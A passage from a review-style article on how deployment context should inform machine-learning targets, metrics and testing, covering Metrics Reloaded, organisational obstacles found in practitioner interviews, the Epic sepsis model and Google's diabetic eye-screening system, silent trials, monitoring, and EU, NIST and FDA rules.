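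Hutchinson and colleagues warn that developers may adopt research metrics for applications without noticing the assumptions behind them. One such assumption, which Russell criticised in the Google Photos case, is that all failures are equivalent. The researchers advise developers to weight each kind of error by its harm, using a cost matrix if there are many classes, or to report the errors separately if the harms can't be compared. Developers can also publish the confusion matrix, a table of how often the model predicted each class for each true class. A reader who weights the errors differently can then recalculate the total harm, as with the counts for ADNEX.

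Even for comparing methods, a standard metric is reliable only if the test set is large enough. In the MICCAI papers, the median difference in accuracy between the best and second-best methods was 0.01, and the median test set had 500 images. Christodoulou and colleagues estimated the probability that the second-ranked method was really at least as good as the first, and found that it was above 5% in 86% of the 43 classification papers they could analyse. They had to assume how often the two methods were right on the same images, but the conclusion held over a range of assumptions. Showing a difference of 0.01 convincingly would take a test set at least eight times as large.

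A hospital choosing between two models needs less certainty than a researcher claiming a scientific advance. Vickers and colleagues compare this with choosing between two bus routes home that take 30 and 35 minutes on average. A person in a hurry should take the faster route, even if the difference is not statistically significant. Similarly, a hospital should normally choose the model with the higher net benefit if both are equally easy to use. More data would still be valuable if the hospital could postpone the decision.

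### A procedure for choosing metrics

*Metrics Reloaded* is meant to make medical imaging researchers choose metrics more carefully. Seventy-three experts developed it between 2020 and 2022 through a Delphi process, in which participants answer repeated rounds of questions to reach a consensus. Each part of the recommendations needed more than 75% agreement.

Users of the procedure first describe their task in a "problem fingerprint", a list of properties that affect the choice of metric. These include whether some errors are worse than others, how common each class is and whether the exact outline of an object matters. A flowchart then leads from the fingerprint to a set of metrics. Finally, the procedure helps users apply the metrics correctly, for example when some patients have more images than others.

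The fingerprint begins with the type of task, because a metric that suits one type can be misleading for another. Suppose a scan shows three tumours, covering 980, 10 and 10 pixels, and a model outlines the largest perfectly but misses the other two. The Dice score, a common measure of overlap, is twice the area shared by the predicted and true regions, divided by the sum of their areas. Here it is 2 × 980 / (980 + 1,000), or 0.99, despite the two missed tumours. If the doctor needs to know how many tumours there are, the team should count how many the model found and missed.

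For a task that gives each image one label, such as detecting pneumonia, the procedure generally recommends expected cost if some errors are worse than others. It also recommends AUC, and a calibration measure if the user wants to assess the probabilities. Maier-Hein and colleagues note that expected cost and net benefit were not well known in medical imaging. A hospital can use the procedure to decide when to use a cost matrix, but it still has to find the costs. The recommendations rest on expert agreement because, as the researchers acknowledge, there is no established way to measure whether one set of metrics is better than another.

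### Has practice changed?

The framework appeared in *Nature Methods* in 2024, and evidence of its uptake since then is limited. *Metrics or Mirage?* (Urooj, Ul Abdien and Madan, 2026) examined 27 papers on models that outline polyps, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. All 27 reported the Dice score, but 25 left out recall, which here measures how much of the polyp the model found. Twenty-five also left out the Hausdorff distance, which measures how far the predicted outline is from the true one. An inaccurate outline could lead a doctor to cut in the wrong place.

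In one example, a prediction had a Dice score of 0.75 but missed about 36% of the polyp, and parts of its outline were 118 pixels from the true one. Most of the models were trained with a loss that gave pixels near the edge up to six times the normal weight, so researchers considered the outline during training but usually didn't report its accuracy. When Urooj and colleagues retested five of the models, which one performed best depended on the metric.

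They conclude that four papers published after the framework continued the old habits. But their own table shows that two of the four reported the Hausdorff distance, compared with none of the other 23. That is a small sign of change in a narrow field, though the framework may not be why those two papers reported it.

Guidance for researchers has begun to incorporate the framework. Under the checklist in *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025), researchers should use established definitions such as those in *Metrics Reloaded*, choose their metrics before starting the analysis and report any later changes.

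## What in organisations keeps deployment context out of development?

A team can choose a suitable target, loss or metric only if it knows what the model is for. The people who build a model often know little about how it will be used, and those who know more may have no say in training.

Most research on this comes from interviews with people who build or manage AI systems. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, on "responsible AI", the industry's name for work on fairness, safety, privacy and similar concerns. More than 120 of the studies reported that companies often gave this work a lower priority than other AI development. The studies most often covered fairness testing, explaining models' outputs and documentation, so their evidence on how teams choose training objectives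 is mostly indirect.

### Handing over a model

In many companies, data scientists build a model and a separate group of software engineers makes it part of a product. In *Socio-Technical Anti-Patterns in Building ML-Enabled Software*, Mailach and Siegmund (2023) studied how this arrangement goes wrong by analysing 73 videos (66 hours) from an online community of people who put machine-learning models into products. They found 17 anti-patterns, or recurring bad practices, in seven contexts. The videos date from April 2020 to May 2022, before the release of ChatGPT.

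Some speakers described handovers that took weeks of meetings and emails, and had to start again with each new version of the model. Sometimes the product team rewrote the whole model. Speakers blamed differences in tools and habits. Data scientists worked like researchers and often gave little thought to the product, while engineers who didn't understand the model treated it as a black box.

The separation can also affect what the model learns to do. When nobody translated the business problem properly into a machine-learning problem, teams optimised the wrong metrics. Some data scientists kept improving a single number, such as accuracy, without knowing whether this made the product more useful. Mailach and Siegmund connect this to interviews with 45 practitioners from 28 organisations that Nahar and colleagues published in 2022. Some model teams in those interviews had received only data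 and a goal of predicting something accurately. A team given only this can't know that one error is worse than another, so it has little reason to look beyond a standard loss.

For *It Comes in Notebooks*, Shome, Cruz and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners in Europe between December 2024 and March 2025 about turning prototypes into products. Developers usually write prototypes in notebooks, which run code in small pieces and show the result of each. A developer who sees a strange table can stop and investigate. Once the code runs automatically, nobody is watching, so the team has to build checks to replace the developer's judgement. Shome and colleagues call this postponed work "oversight debt". One team that processed claims set up an alert for a fall in automatic approvals, which could indicate fraud.

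Another participant's colleagues deliberately withheld some development decisions from the operations team to save time on coordination. As a result, data errors went unnoticed, because they made the model's predictions worse without stopping the system. The participant said one changed database query could have caused damage close to millions of euros. The company then introduced automatic alerts.

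Teams have a sensible reason to postpone some of this work, since many prototypes never reach users or end up being used differently than their developers expected. Shome and colleagues point out that preparing a prototype for production early makes sense only if the developer knows that the company will deploy it, and in what form. By the same reasoning, a team might not want to estimate the harm of each error for a prototype that the company will probably abandon. But if the company keeps the prototype, someone has to reconsider its target and loss, and a separate engineering team may not know that these were provisional.

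Many of the speakers in the videos recommended putting data scientists and engineers in the same team. Some also wanted the data scientists to stay close to the people whose problem the model was meant to solve. Neither study measured whether models built by such teams suit their use better. The problem extends beyond the handover. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, lists obstacles to monitoring models after release, including fragmented ownership, unclear accountability and difficulty in linking technical metrics to business outcomes.

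### What teams get rewarded for

Even a team that knows the context may have little reason to act on it. Cabrera, Fu and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 practitioners for *Zeno*, all of whom worked to improve overall scores such as accuracy. They knew these scores could mislead, and all also tried their models on real-world cases. One data scientist tested a text-analysis model separately for each client after finding that it did worse on types of text missing from its training data, such as healthcare notes. But managers at the company often made decisions based solely on a high F1 score, even though clients needed different trade-offs between precision and recall.

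Short planning cycles also make it harder to get attention for possible harms. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) draws on interviews, held between February and July 2023, with 26 people in the United States who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies. Product teams typically had goals for the next two weeks to three months, such as releasing a feature, while the harms that worried the ethics staff were often speculative and hard to quantify. One interviewee contrasted the ethics staff's arguments with a promise to add 20% to the company's main metric by the end of the quarter. Success was also hard to prove, because nobody sees a harm that has been prevented.

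Teams that consider responsible AI late in development have fewer ways to fix problems. One interviewee said that the vast majority of product teams seemed to think about it only at the very end, so this person concentrated on fixes that were still possible then and spent less time recommending larger ones, such as collecting new data. A team can still change a decision threshold shortly before release, but to correct a bad target it would have to retrain the model, and perhaps collect new labels first.

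Incentives differ between types of harm too. In interviews for *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025), some participants said they had little incentive to measure representational harms, such as demeaning portrayals of a social group, and more incentive to measure failures in the quality of service. This may be because a company may lose customers if its product works badly for them, while a demeaning output can harm people who have never been its customers.

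Earlier studies had found similar problems. Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners and surveyed another 267 for *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Deng and colleagues cite it as one of the studies in which teams reacted to outside reports of bias instead of looking for it themselves. Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues interviewed 53 practitioners in India, Africa and the United States for *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"* (2021). They found that organisations undervalued data work even though bad data caused failures later. The videos that Mailach and Siegmund analysed suggest one reason this persists. A department that supplies data to another team uses its own resources and often gets nothing in return, so it may refuse or ignore requests.

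### Too few people and too little access

Limited resources also constrain small organisations. Hopkins and Booth documented this in *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech* (2021), based on 17 interviews with people at organisations such as start-ups. Newer research largely confirms it. Cabrera and colleagues found that bigger companies could spend more time on detailed evaluation and build their own tools for it. Deng and colleagues report that people at start-ups often knew that checking for bias was important but had little time for it while their companies were struggling to survive.

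Organisations with larger budgets can still struggle with evaluation, though. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) studied 19 practitioners who evaluated products built on large language models. A five-person start-up and a large enterprise had similar trouble defining what to measure and turning the results into improvements. The study didn't systematically compare organisations of different sizes, so this only hints that some difficulties come from the task itself.

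Large companies may also choose to spend their money elsewhere. According to Deng and colleagues, many studies describe responsible-AI teams as severely understaffed because companies assign most engineers to developing the core model. Practitioners often lack training too. In a 2023 study, many ran every fairness metric in a software toolkit without understanding what the metrics meant, then picked some to argue that their model was fair. Hiring more staff without better training might only produce more such tests.

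Developers also have trouble getting access to specialists outside the team who could explain what an error leads to, and who are expensive and busy. Deng and colleagues describe two studies in which attempts to involve them in evaluating models failed because budgets were too small and schedules didn't match, even though the company's responsible-AI staff were strongly interested. Every healthcare study in the review found that privacy and compliance rules made it hard for developers to share internal data with clinicians or other medical staff.

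Companies have involved end users more since 2023, but mostly through staff such as user researchers and after the core features are final. Users can then report failures but have little influence on what the model was trained to do. For instance, a hospital's patients might reveal that a missed diagnosis is much worse than the developers had assumed, but only after the developers had chosen the target and the data.

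### Seeing a harm without being able to change the model

Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed a scientist whose ethics team had joined a major project three months before its launch. The instructions were, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best." The company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures.

Ethics staff in the study generally had much more control over finding and measuring problems than over fixing them. Measuring a problem doesn't interfere with a product team's goals, but fixing it may delay the launch or make the product less profitable. One ethics team got a fairness metric added to its company's A/B testing system, which compares versions of a product on real users. Engineers could then see the metric next to the business figures, but they weren't required to act on it.

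Several interviewees thought product teams should make the final decision. One pointed out that a model also has to be useful and affordable, and that product managers are responsible for weighing these things against fairness. This division of labour is reasonable if the managers' own goals include limiting possible harms. If their goals cover only growth and release dates, they have a reason to give harm too little weight, however good the ethics team's measurements are.

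Older interview studies reached similar conclusions. Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021) and identified weak accountability for decisions and haphazard priorities as major obstacles. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), ethics workers described product teams as mostly agreeable but still struggled to get their recommendations carried out. They needed the authority to require changes before a launch. Ahlawat and colleagues add that ethics teams can lose such authority quickly because they depend on the support of particular executives. Several people interviewed for that study lost their jobs before or after their interviews.

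People who label training data have even less influence. They see individual cases and may notice that the instructions are biased or don't fit the data. But Deng and colleagues found that labellers, who often work for outside contractors under tight deadlines, have few ways to report such problems to the developers. Because the model learns to predict their labels, any unreported flaw in the instructions carries over into the target variable.

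### Suppliers who never see the use

Many companies build their products from models, data and services that other companies supply. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers about responsibility in such arrangements. Software engineers like to build in modules, which others can use without knowing how they work inside. This makes large systems manageable, but the researchers explain in a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute that it also makes it harder to know whether the data were biased or how someone will use the finished module. The engineers they interviewed tended to see questions about harm as outside their role or ability.

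A supplier's objective can conflict with a customer's use. In one case from interviews by Cabrera and colleagues, a speech-training company used Google's service to transcribe recordings, and its product had to detect filler words such as "um". After an update, Google's model stopped detecting them. Many other customers would probably prefer a transcript without filler words, so a change that was a serious fault for this company could be an improvement for a journalist. The company couldn't change the model and switched to Amazon's service.

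For *An Empirical Exploration of Trust Dynamics in LLM Supply Chains*, Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2024) interviewed 71 practitioners at ten organisations that develop, deploy or use large language models. In their preliminary findings, developers had to trust customers to keep to the intended uses and add their own safeguards. Customers had to trust their employees or users to handle bad outputs properly.

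This trust has to make up for knowledge that each party lacks. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains that a model's developer knows its limitations but not how people will use it. The company that adapts the model to a particular use is often smaller and less technically skilled. The user knows most about the task but may never hear about failures the developer has already found. Companies can't always share information with each other. Deng and colleagues describe a provider that wants to check its system for bias but would need sensitive data held by the separate company that built the application.

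### When context does shape the objective

Developers of optimisation models, which plan things like delivery routes and staff schedules, seem to spend much more time finding out what their clients want. Lawless, Schoeffer and Udell interviewed 15 of them in the United States for *It Was a Magical Box* (2025). Clients' first descriptions of a problem were often vague or contradictory, so the developers clarified the goal through regular meetings, documents and site visits. Some wrote the requirements in ordinary language before turning them into mathematics. One described repeatedly proposing a solution, collecting feedback and asking the client again what the real goal was.

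The work itself probably encourages this, because an optimiser can't produce a plan until someone has specified what to minimise and which constraints the plan must satisfy. A developer with labelled images can train a classifier with cross-entropy without asking anyone about the consequences of its errors. However, the study didn't compare the two kinds of developer directly. Six of the 15 participants were doctoral students, and all of them described projects they had chosen themselves, which may have been the more successful ones.

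Machine-learning teams have also changed since the earlier interviews. Deng and colleagues found that more companies had established procedures for fairness testing from 2023 onwards. Several studies from 2024 and 2025 describe teams that considered possible harm to marginalised groups while still defining the prediction task. By contrast, staff in the car-loan project that Passi and Barocas followed in 2017 never explicitly debated such harm.

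Several things made this kind of work easier. Some companies included documentation in employees' performance targets. Work on explaining models gained support when customers visibly asked for it. One study of German practitioners credited the country's tradition of works councils, which represent employees, with helping to establish ethical frameworks at companies. Regulation, or the expectation of it, gave staff an argument managers would listen to.

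Ahlawat and colleagues describe how some ethics teams gained influence over releases. Reviews were optional at first, and ethics staff had to persuade product teams to take part. The reviews later became compulsory with support from company leaders. Senior leaders read the review documents closely, and some questioned whether teams had picked only favourable data. Other ethics teams agreed on joint performance targets with product teams. At one social media company, the ethics team lacked the demographic data that most published fairness measures require, so it devised a metric for how much individual users' experiences differed.

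Ethics staff could often get a change made by presenting it as a matter of regulation or product quality, but companies rarely prioritised harms that fitted neither description. Even when organisations formally required fairness testing, they rarely assigned people with the expertise to do it, according to studies of finance, human resources and healthcare cited by Deng and colleagues.

Changes in practitioners' attitudes are easier to document than changes in the models they build. One researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023, and they reported a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. Interviewing the same people twice gives better evidence of change than comparing two unrelated samples, but it doesn't show that their companies' models did less harm.

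### How much does each obstacle matter?

Almost all of this evidence is people's accounts of their own work. The interview studies in the review by Deng and colleagues averaged 27 participants, and only nine of the 161 papers included anyone from Asia. Researchers often recruit through professional networks, which tends to attract people who already care about the subject. Ahlawat and colleagues spoke to ethics staff but not to the product teams that turned down their proposals, who might have given different reasons.

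The videos that Mailach and Siegmund analysed avoid some of these problems, because the speakers weren't answering researchers' questions. But most speakers held leading positions, and Mailach and Siegmund began by searching the transcripts for the word "team", which favours organisational explanations. They also warn against treating the most frequently mentioned problems as the most severe. Similarly, the 120 or more papers that reported low priority for responsible AI show that the complaint is common, but not how much the models would improve if companies gave the work more priority.

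Measuring that would take experiments, and Deng and colleagues found only two controlled experiments among the 161 papers. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, ran one of the few that varied the conditions under which people build models. About 400 machine-learning engineers each developed a model to predict people's performance in maths from biographical details, then applied it to 20,000 new people. The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four groups:

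| Group | Training data | Additional help |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unrepresentative sample | None |
| 2 | Representative sample | None |
| 3 | Unrepresentative sample | A reminder that algorithms can be biased |
| 4 | Unrepresentative sample | The reminder and a plain-language guide to correcting the sample |

Within each group, the engineers also had different incentives to perform well. Training data had the largest effect on bias. About a third of the benefit of better data came from the engineers' behaviour, because those with representative data worked longer and responded more strongly to the incentives. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making them less variable rather than less biased. Engineers who understood the guide reduced bias, but most didn't follow it, and their models were worse than those of engineers who received only the reminder.

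These results suggest that the obstacles interact. Rewarding a team for reducing harm may achieve little if another department won't give it suitable data, and written guidance may achieve little if nobody has time to learn how to use it. But about 80% of the participants were taking a machine-learning course and built their models as graded homework. They all had the same fixed target, with no client to consult or product manager to persuade, so the experiment can't show how much handovers, lack of authority or supply chains contribute.

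## How is deployment context assessed before release?

Before releasing a model, a team can find out how people will use it and test it under those conditions. If this work is incomplete, it can miss serious problems. Two medical systems, one for sepsis and one for diabetic eye disease, did well in their developers' tests, but researchers found serious problems when they studied the systems in hospitals and clinics.

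### A sepsis model that followed the doctors

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. About a third of the patients who die in US hospitals have it. Early treatment saves lives, but the symptoms are vague. In 2018 the health-software company Epic Systems released the Epic Sepsis Model, which uses a hospital's electronic records to give each patient a risk score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

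In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. The model's AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis. Clinicians would have had to evaluate about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

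Clinicians were already treating many of the sepsis patients the system found. Only 183 of the flagged patients, about one in 38, had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time. If no other alerts could have helped anyone, the system would do more good than harm only if a missed chance to treat sepsis earlier were at least 37 times as bad as a useless alert.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap. Epic's developers had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model was therefore trained to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis. But an Epic spokesperson told TechTarget that the model was meant to find "the harder to recognize patients who otherwise might have been missed". A patient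 whose sepsis nobody recognised might not count as a case in Epic's training data.

The inputs had a related problem. Doctors don't usually order blood cultures or antibiotics until a patient has symptoms, so these orders reveal that somebody already suspects an infection. Jenna Wiens, a computer scientist at Michigan, suspected that the model was picking up such clues, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’* (2024). Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested this on 77,582 hospital stays by changing which of the model's predictions they counted:

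| Predictions counted | AUC | Alerts that were correct | Sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Also before clinicians ordered any related test or treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of the stays, so an alert in the last row was practically no evidence of sepsis. This row matters most to patients because in 85% of the stays with sepsis, clinicians had ordered a related test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. Some of the fall in AUC could instead be due to having less data of any kind early in a stay.

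Epic could have found this problem before release. Hospital records show when orders were placed, so its developers could have left out every prediction made after a clinician had acted. They would first have had to ask when a doctor needs the score. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it didn't use the definition of sepsis that matters to patients. Hospitals could also have tested the model on their own records before switching it on.

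In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can adjust using their own past data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version. Its AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when only predictions made before clinicians had acted were counted. Useful early prediction was therefore possible, so a shortage of early data can't fully explain the first version's failure.

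At thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases, between 74% and 87% of the patients flagged by the new model did not have sepsis. The researchers counted patients as having sepsis only if they had received cultures and antibiotics, so their test could not measure how well the model finds sepsis in patients whom clinicians never treat. As of August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations used the new model, and more than 100 still used the first version.

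### An eye-screening system that rejected photos

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, but treatment works well if doctors find the damage early. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retina specialists. Nurses photograph patients' eyes and send the images to a specialist, a process that can take up to ten weeks. Google built a system that could grade an image in less than ten minutes.

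*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) reports a test of a deep-learning system on about 25,000 images from Thailand's national screening programme. The system caught 97% of cases that needed a referral, compared with 74% for the programme's human graders, but raised slightly more false alarms.

For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues then observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that were using the system. To protect its accuracy, the developers had designed it to reject poor-quality images. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020).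 Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse could see no sign of disease. The system also had to upload every image, and one nurse with a slow connection said the clinic had screened only ten patients in two hours.

The accuracy tests did not account for the harm done by a rejection. Each rejection leads to a referral, so the right quality threshold depends on how burdensome a referral is. A patient far from a specialist could lose a day's wages and have to make a long journey.

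Google could have identified the problem of ungradable images earlier. In the 2019 test, the system, the human grader or both could not grade 4,595 of 29,943 images, about 15%. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues excluded these images, warned that this might have inflated the results, and wrote that the problem needed attention before anyone deployed such a system. Counting the ungradable images required no new fieldwork because they came from past screening, but learning about the lighting, the internet connections and the nurses' frustration required visits to clinics.

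The visits led the team to stop automatically referring patients with ungradable images and have eye specialists first review those images alongside the patients' medical records, as Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*. In a later test with 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites, the system caught 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for retina specialists, as Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) report in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*.

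Image quality was still a problem years later. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) checked images from 4,537 patients after the system had screened more than 600,000 people in India. Among gradable images, the system caught 97.0% of severe cases and graded the rest as moderate, so those patients also got a referral. But it rejected 20.9% of images as ungradable, compared with 13.1% for expert graders. Among patients over 60, it rejected nearly a third of images. Brant and colleagues explain that the developers had set the quality threshold to favour accurate diagnosis, and that each institution could in principle choose a different one.

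### Describing the use before choosing the tests

A team should begin by stating the intended use precisely enough that a test could show the model is unfit for it. "Predict sepsis" is too vague, because the first Epic model could do that by recognising patients doctors were already treating. A better statement is "identify patients with sepsis before clinicians have ordered tests or treatment, early enough to start antibiotics sooner".

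The team then needs to find out who will use the model, whom it will affect and how people do the work now. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) proposes a process for this. It is mainly for organisations deciding whether to adopt an AI system, but a developer could use it before training.

The team starts with existing information, such as the system's purpose, the people involved, the limits on their time, and any relevant rules and records. It then uses interviews, workshops and documents to learn what matters to those people. It turns their concerns into defined, measurable concepts and describes how the system's behaviour might lead to each outcome. Holmes and colleagues suggest that language models can help by summarising long documents. But documents rarely mention informal workarounds or time pressure, so the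 team usually has to ask people about those directly.

The result is a "Context Brief", which Holmes and colleagues illustrate with a hypothetical rail company that wants to use AI to help choose staff for safety-critical control rooms. The system ranks applicants, and a chatbot answers questions about them. Managers might ask whether the tool saves time or creates extra work, which the team would record as a question about productivity. They might also ask whether staff will rely on the tool too much.

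Over-reliance could arise, according to the brief, if screeners with many applications and little time start to trust the top-ranked candidates by default. The system might also rank people by skills other than those needed to manage a disruption on the railway. The brief lists what is still unknown, including how often screeners would overrule the ranking and whether anyone would record it.

The company can use this to decide which kind of test it needs. It can check on a computer whether the ranking favours relevant skills, but to measure over-reliance it has to watch screeners use the tool under realistic time pressure. The same exercise might have helped Google, because a team that traced on paper one patient's visit to a Thai clinic would have had to write down what happens after the system rejects an image.

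Holmes and colleagues acknowledge that their invented case can't show how the process would work with real deadlines, budgets and office politics. The process also depends on accurate internal documents and on staff who know how to draw out this information, and many organisations have neither. It doesn't determine the final metrics or provide a rule for converting what people say into a cost matrix or a loss function.

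### From foreseeable errors to tests

Once the team knows the workflow, it can list what might go wrong at each step. Besides false alarms and missed cases, the list should cover late and missing results. The sepsis model gave correct alerts too late to be useful, and the eye system often returned no result. The list should also include foreseeable misuse, such as a rail company's screeners rejecting everyone outside the top ten when the supplier intended the ranking only as an aid.

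The team can then turn each item into a test with a measurable result:

| Question about the use | Test | Result in the two cases |
|---|---|---|
| Do alerts arrive before doctors act? | Count only predictions made before the first order | The first sepsis model's AUC fell from 0.87 to 0.47 |
| How much work do alerts create? | Count the flagged patients for each true case | About eight for the first sepsis model |
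| How often is there no answer? | Count rejections on images from ordinary clinics | More than a fifth in the Thai clinics |
| Does one threshold suit every site? | Find the threshold that catches 60% of cases at each site | Between 14 and 37 for the second sepsis model |

The last row shows the risk of copying another hospital's threshold. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so Michigan would have missed more than 40% of its cases if it had used Emory's. The first model's AUC also varied widely in external tests, from 0.47 to 0.83 according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. A good result at one hospital was therefore weak evidence of how the model would perform at another.

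The way a team counts alerts should also match how staff will use them. Wong and colleagues found that if a hospital wanted each alert from the second model to warn of sepsis within the next 12 hours, staff would have to handle or silence between 21 and 35 alerts for each correct one. If staff instead used an alert to put a patient on a watchlist for the rest of the stay, the figure fell to between four and eight. A hospital might reasonably reject the model for 12-hour warnings but accept the same model for a watchlist.

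As when choosing a target, the team should decide before testing which results would stop the release.

### Silent trials

Tests on old records can miss problems that occur when data arrive in real time. In a silent trial, the model runs on live data, but the people making decisions don't see its output. The team later compares the predictions with what happened.

For example, the second sepsis model needs a blood count to make reliable predictions during a patient's first hour in hospital, and some hospitals get that result faster than others. Between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases at the four health systems met the criteria within the first hour and before a blood count was available, so the model could not have warned of them. A hospital could use a silent trial to find out how often this happens with its own laboratory.

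Running the model silently also keeps it from influencing the outcomes used to judge it. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics. Under the definition in the 2026 study, those orders help determine whether a patient counts as having sepsis, so an alert could contribute to the result that makes it appear correct. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new model was introduced, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

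They would still have preferred to run both versions silently at the same time, but could run only the old model in the background because the hospitals already relied on the alerts. A silent trial is therefore easiest before the first release, when no one depends on the system yet.

A silent trial can't show how people respond to a model, because they don't see its output. It would have revealed how many images Google's system rejected, but not that nurses would waste time retaking them or that patients would struggle to attend another appointment. In the later Thai study, clinics used the system while retina specialists checked every image as a safeguard.

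### Monitoring after release

Even a well-tested model can perform worse when patients, equipment or working habits change. Monitoring means collecting data continually to check whether a model still works as intended.

Many monitoring tools look for drift, a change in the model's inputs or outputs over time. But a team can't decide what to do from drift alone. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shop with a model that predicts which customers will leave. Visits from younger customers suddenly drop. If the cause is a marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers, the team should wait. If a competitor's sale has changed how younger customers behave, the team may need to retrain the model. If a change to the database has corrupted the data, the team should repair it. The statistics look the same in all three cases, so the team also needs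 to know about the campaign, the competitor and the database.

Leest and colleagues found that organisations often keep this knowledge in chat messages and personal notes. Engineers use their own judgement to write rules, such as raising an alert if the share of premium accounts changes by more than 10%, and other teams may never learn the reasons for them. A written description of the deployment context could also help here by recording what normal use looks like.

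The main fault in the first sepsis model was that it flagged patients whom doctors already suspected of having sepsis. Drift detection would not have exposed this fault, because it was there from the start and did not depend on any change in the model's inputs. To find such a fault, a team has to check whether the system achieves its purpose, for instance by counting how many patients are treated earlier because of an alert.

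Checking outcomes takes more effort. In the Indian study, the researchers sampled about 400 images each quarter, and three ophthalmologists graded each one. The final analysis included only images on which all three reached a consensus, so it may have left out some of the hardest cases. Brant and colleagues recommend that all companies selling such systems publish this kind of check, although they acknowledge the cost.

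There is little evidence about which monitoring methods work best. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* covers 78 monitoring approaches and tools. Of these, 45 had no formal evaluation, 24 had only offline or controlled tests, and nine had been evaluated in live use.

### What laws and standards require

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, including the specific context and conditions, as described in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. It defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside that purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. If the rail company's supplier could predict that busy screeners would reject people on rank alone, the supplier couldn't ignore that risk just because its instructions advised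 against the practice.

Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse matter most for systems the EU AI Act classes as high-risk, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. Providers must assess the risks of both. They must test the system against metrics and thresholds they chose beforehand to suit its purpose, and their data must reflect the setting where people will use it. They must also monitor the system after release.

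Some organisations that use high-risk systems, including public bodies and lenders that score applicants' credit, must separately assess the impact on people's fundamental rights before first use. They have to describe how they will use the system, whom it may affect and what harm it could do. By then the supplier has usually finished training, so the assessment is more likely to change how an organisation uses the model than what the model has learned.

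Under the original text of the EU AI Act, most duties for high-risk systems were to start on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices on 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The dates that apply to providers are in the latest consolidated text.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. In Map, one of the framework's four parts, NIST asks organisations to document a system's intended purposes, the settings where people will use it, and its likely benefits and harms. NIST also asks them to examine the potential costs of errors, including non-monetary ones. This is similar to drawing up a cost matrix, but an organisation can follow the framework without putting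 numbers on those costs or using them in training.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) infers a medical device's intended use from labels, advertising and other evidence of the manufacturer's intent. The intended use helps determine how strictly the FDA regulates the device and what evidence the manufacturer must provide. A system that helps a specialist read images may therefore need different evidence from one that makes referrals on its own, even if both contain the same model.

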